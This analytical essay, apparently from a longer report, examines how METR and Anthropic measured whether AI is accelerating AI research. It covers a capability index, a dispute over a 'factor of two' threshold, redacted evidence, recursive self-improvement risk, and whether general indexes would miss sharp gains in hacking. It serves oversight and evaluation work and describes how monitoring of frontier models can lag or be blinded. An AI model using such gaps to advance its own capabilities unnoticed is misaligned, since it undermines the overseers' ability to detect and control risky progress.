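In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability. It thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and was using its own tests as a supplement.

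METR reported that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence was information from Anthropic and the model's performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to public models, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while the length of the checkable tasks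 they could complete kept growing exponentially.

### Why such tasks can mislead in both directions

Success on checkable tasks can overstate research ability. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the result, so models get the most practice at work that is easiest to test. The evaluator has also already done part of the research by choosing a question and deciding what would count as an answer. On METR's open-ended task, Mythos 5 focused on the wrong measures of success. A test that supplied the measure would have hidden this weakness.

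Results on checkable tasks can also understate how much a model speeds up research, particularly if evaluators use them only to ask whether it could replace a researcher. Suppose checkable work takes up 70% of a team's time and the model makes it ten times as fast, while people do the remaining 30% at their old speed. The project then takes 37% as long, so research is about 2.7 times as fast even though the model can't replace anyone. METR raised this problem in its May review, objecting that Anthropic had overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

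The example also shows why a tenfold gain on tests need not mean a tenfold gain in research. Even if the checkable work took no time, the project would be only 3.3 times as fast. To learn the effect on research, an evaluator needs to know how researchers spend their time and how quickly they can check and use what the model produces.

### Using a general index to watch for acceleration

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI and not to inputs such as more computing power.

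Anthropic measures overall progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. Analysts can compare how fast the leading scores rose before and after a given date. If the index gained 10 points a year before that date and 20 points a year after it, the pace of progress doubled.

A general index is easier to defend for AI research than for persuasion, because AI research at these companies produces general capability. If the research speeds up, their models should improve faster across many tasks, and the index measures that improvement directly. For persuasion, an index is at best a predictor, because in the earlier experiments changing only the prompt made the same model more persuasive.

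METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether such an acceleration had happened. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

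Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how the result depended on the analysis:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Estimates also depend on whether they include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who can see only released models may therefore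 notice an acceleration late.

The factor also depends on the scale having equal units, which Gregory Lewis disputes. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to more complex work.

METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because of the redactions, the public case for a factor of two is weaker than the case METR saw, and readers have to trust METR's judgment about the evidence they can't see.

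The index can't show what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

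A doubling on the index could reflect a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, points out that progress depends on computing power as well as better methods. If only the methods improve faster, their rate of improvement must rise perhaps two to three times to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Other assumptions would give quite different answers, but the calculation shows why a general index is a poor measure of how much help individual researchers get.

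Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes whether AI will soon automate research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. The second depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research labour, how much research that labour can produce without more computing power, and how much that research further improves AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings make rapid automation much more likely, but leaves open whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit the acceleration, which a rising index alone would not settle.

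### The dispute over a factor of two

In the public version of its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

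In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR has the better argument about the wording. When the plausible range runs from well below the threshold of two to well above it, 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same result, and a reader told only that the figure is below the threshold will overestimate the company's margin.

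The disagreement continued after METR published its findings in November. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not treat the model as having crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected that this ignored METR's estimate. Yet in a filing for its stock-market listing earlier that month, the company had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who reports this statement, thought METR's findings suggested that Anthropic had already met it.

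### General thresholds or specific tests

Setting thresholds on general capability makes sense when the danger consists of many skills improving together. A company that waited for proof of a separate "AI research ability" could find its research moving twice as fast before any test isolated the cause. A general threshold can also cover skills that nobody thought to test, and it remains useful when one benchmark saturates.

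But developers can raise some skills sharply without improving everything else. Hacking is a likely case because a computer can often check whether an attempt worked, which makes success easy to reward in training. A general index might barely reflect the improvement. If the index is a simple average of 40 benchmarks, two of them on hacking, a 30-point rise on those two would raise it by only 1.5 points. A threshold on such an index could also make a company restrict a model that had improved at mathematics but not at attacking networks.

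General indexes also show an acceleration late, because research speeds up before the company finishes training the resulting models, and analysts then need several models to estimate a new trend. Tests of particular research tasks and records of how staff use AI can give earlier warning and help show whether AI caused the acceleration, which Anthropic's threshold requires.

For AI research, it makes sense to set the main threshold on the rate of general progress and use specific tests to look for early signs and causes. For hacking, the threshold should be an absolute level of performance on realistic operations, with no subtraction for general competence. A jump in the general index would be a good reason to repeat the hacking tests, which shouldn't be skipped just because the index is flat.
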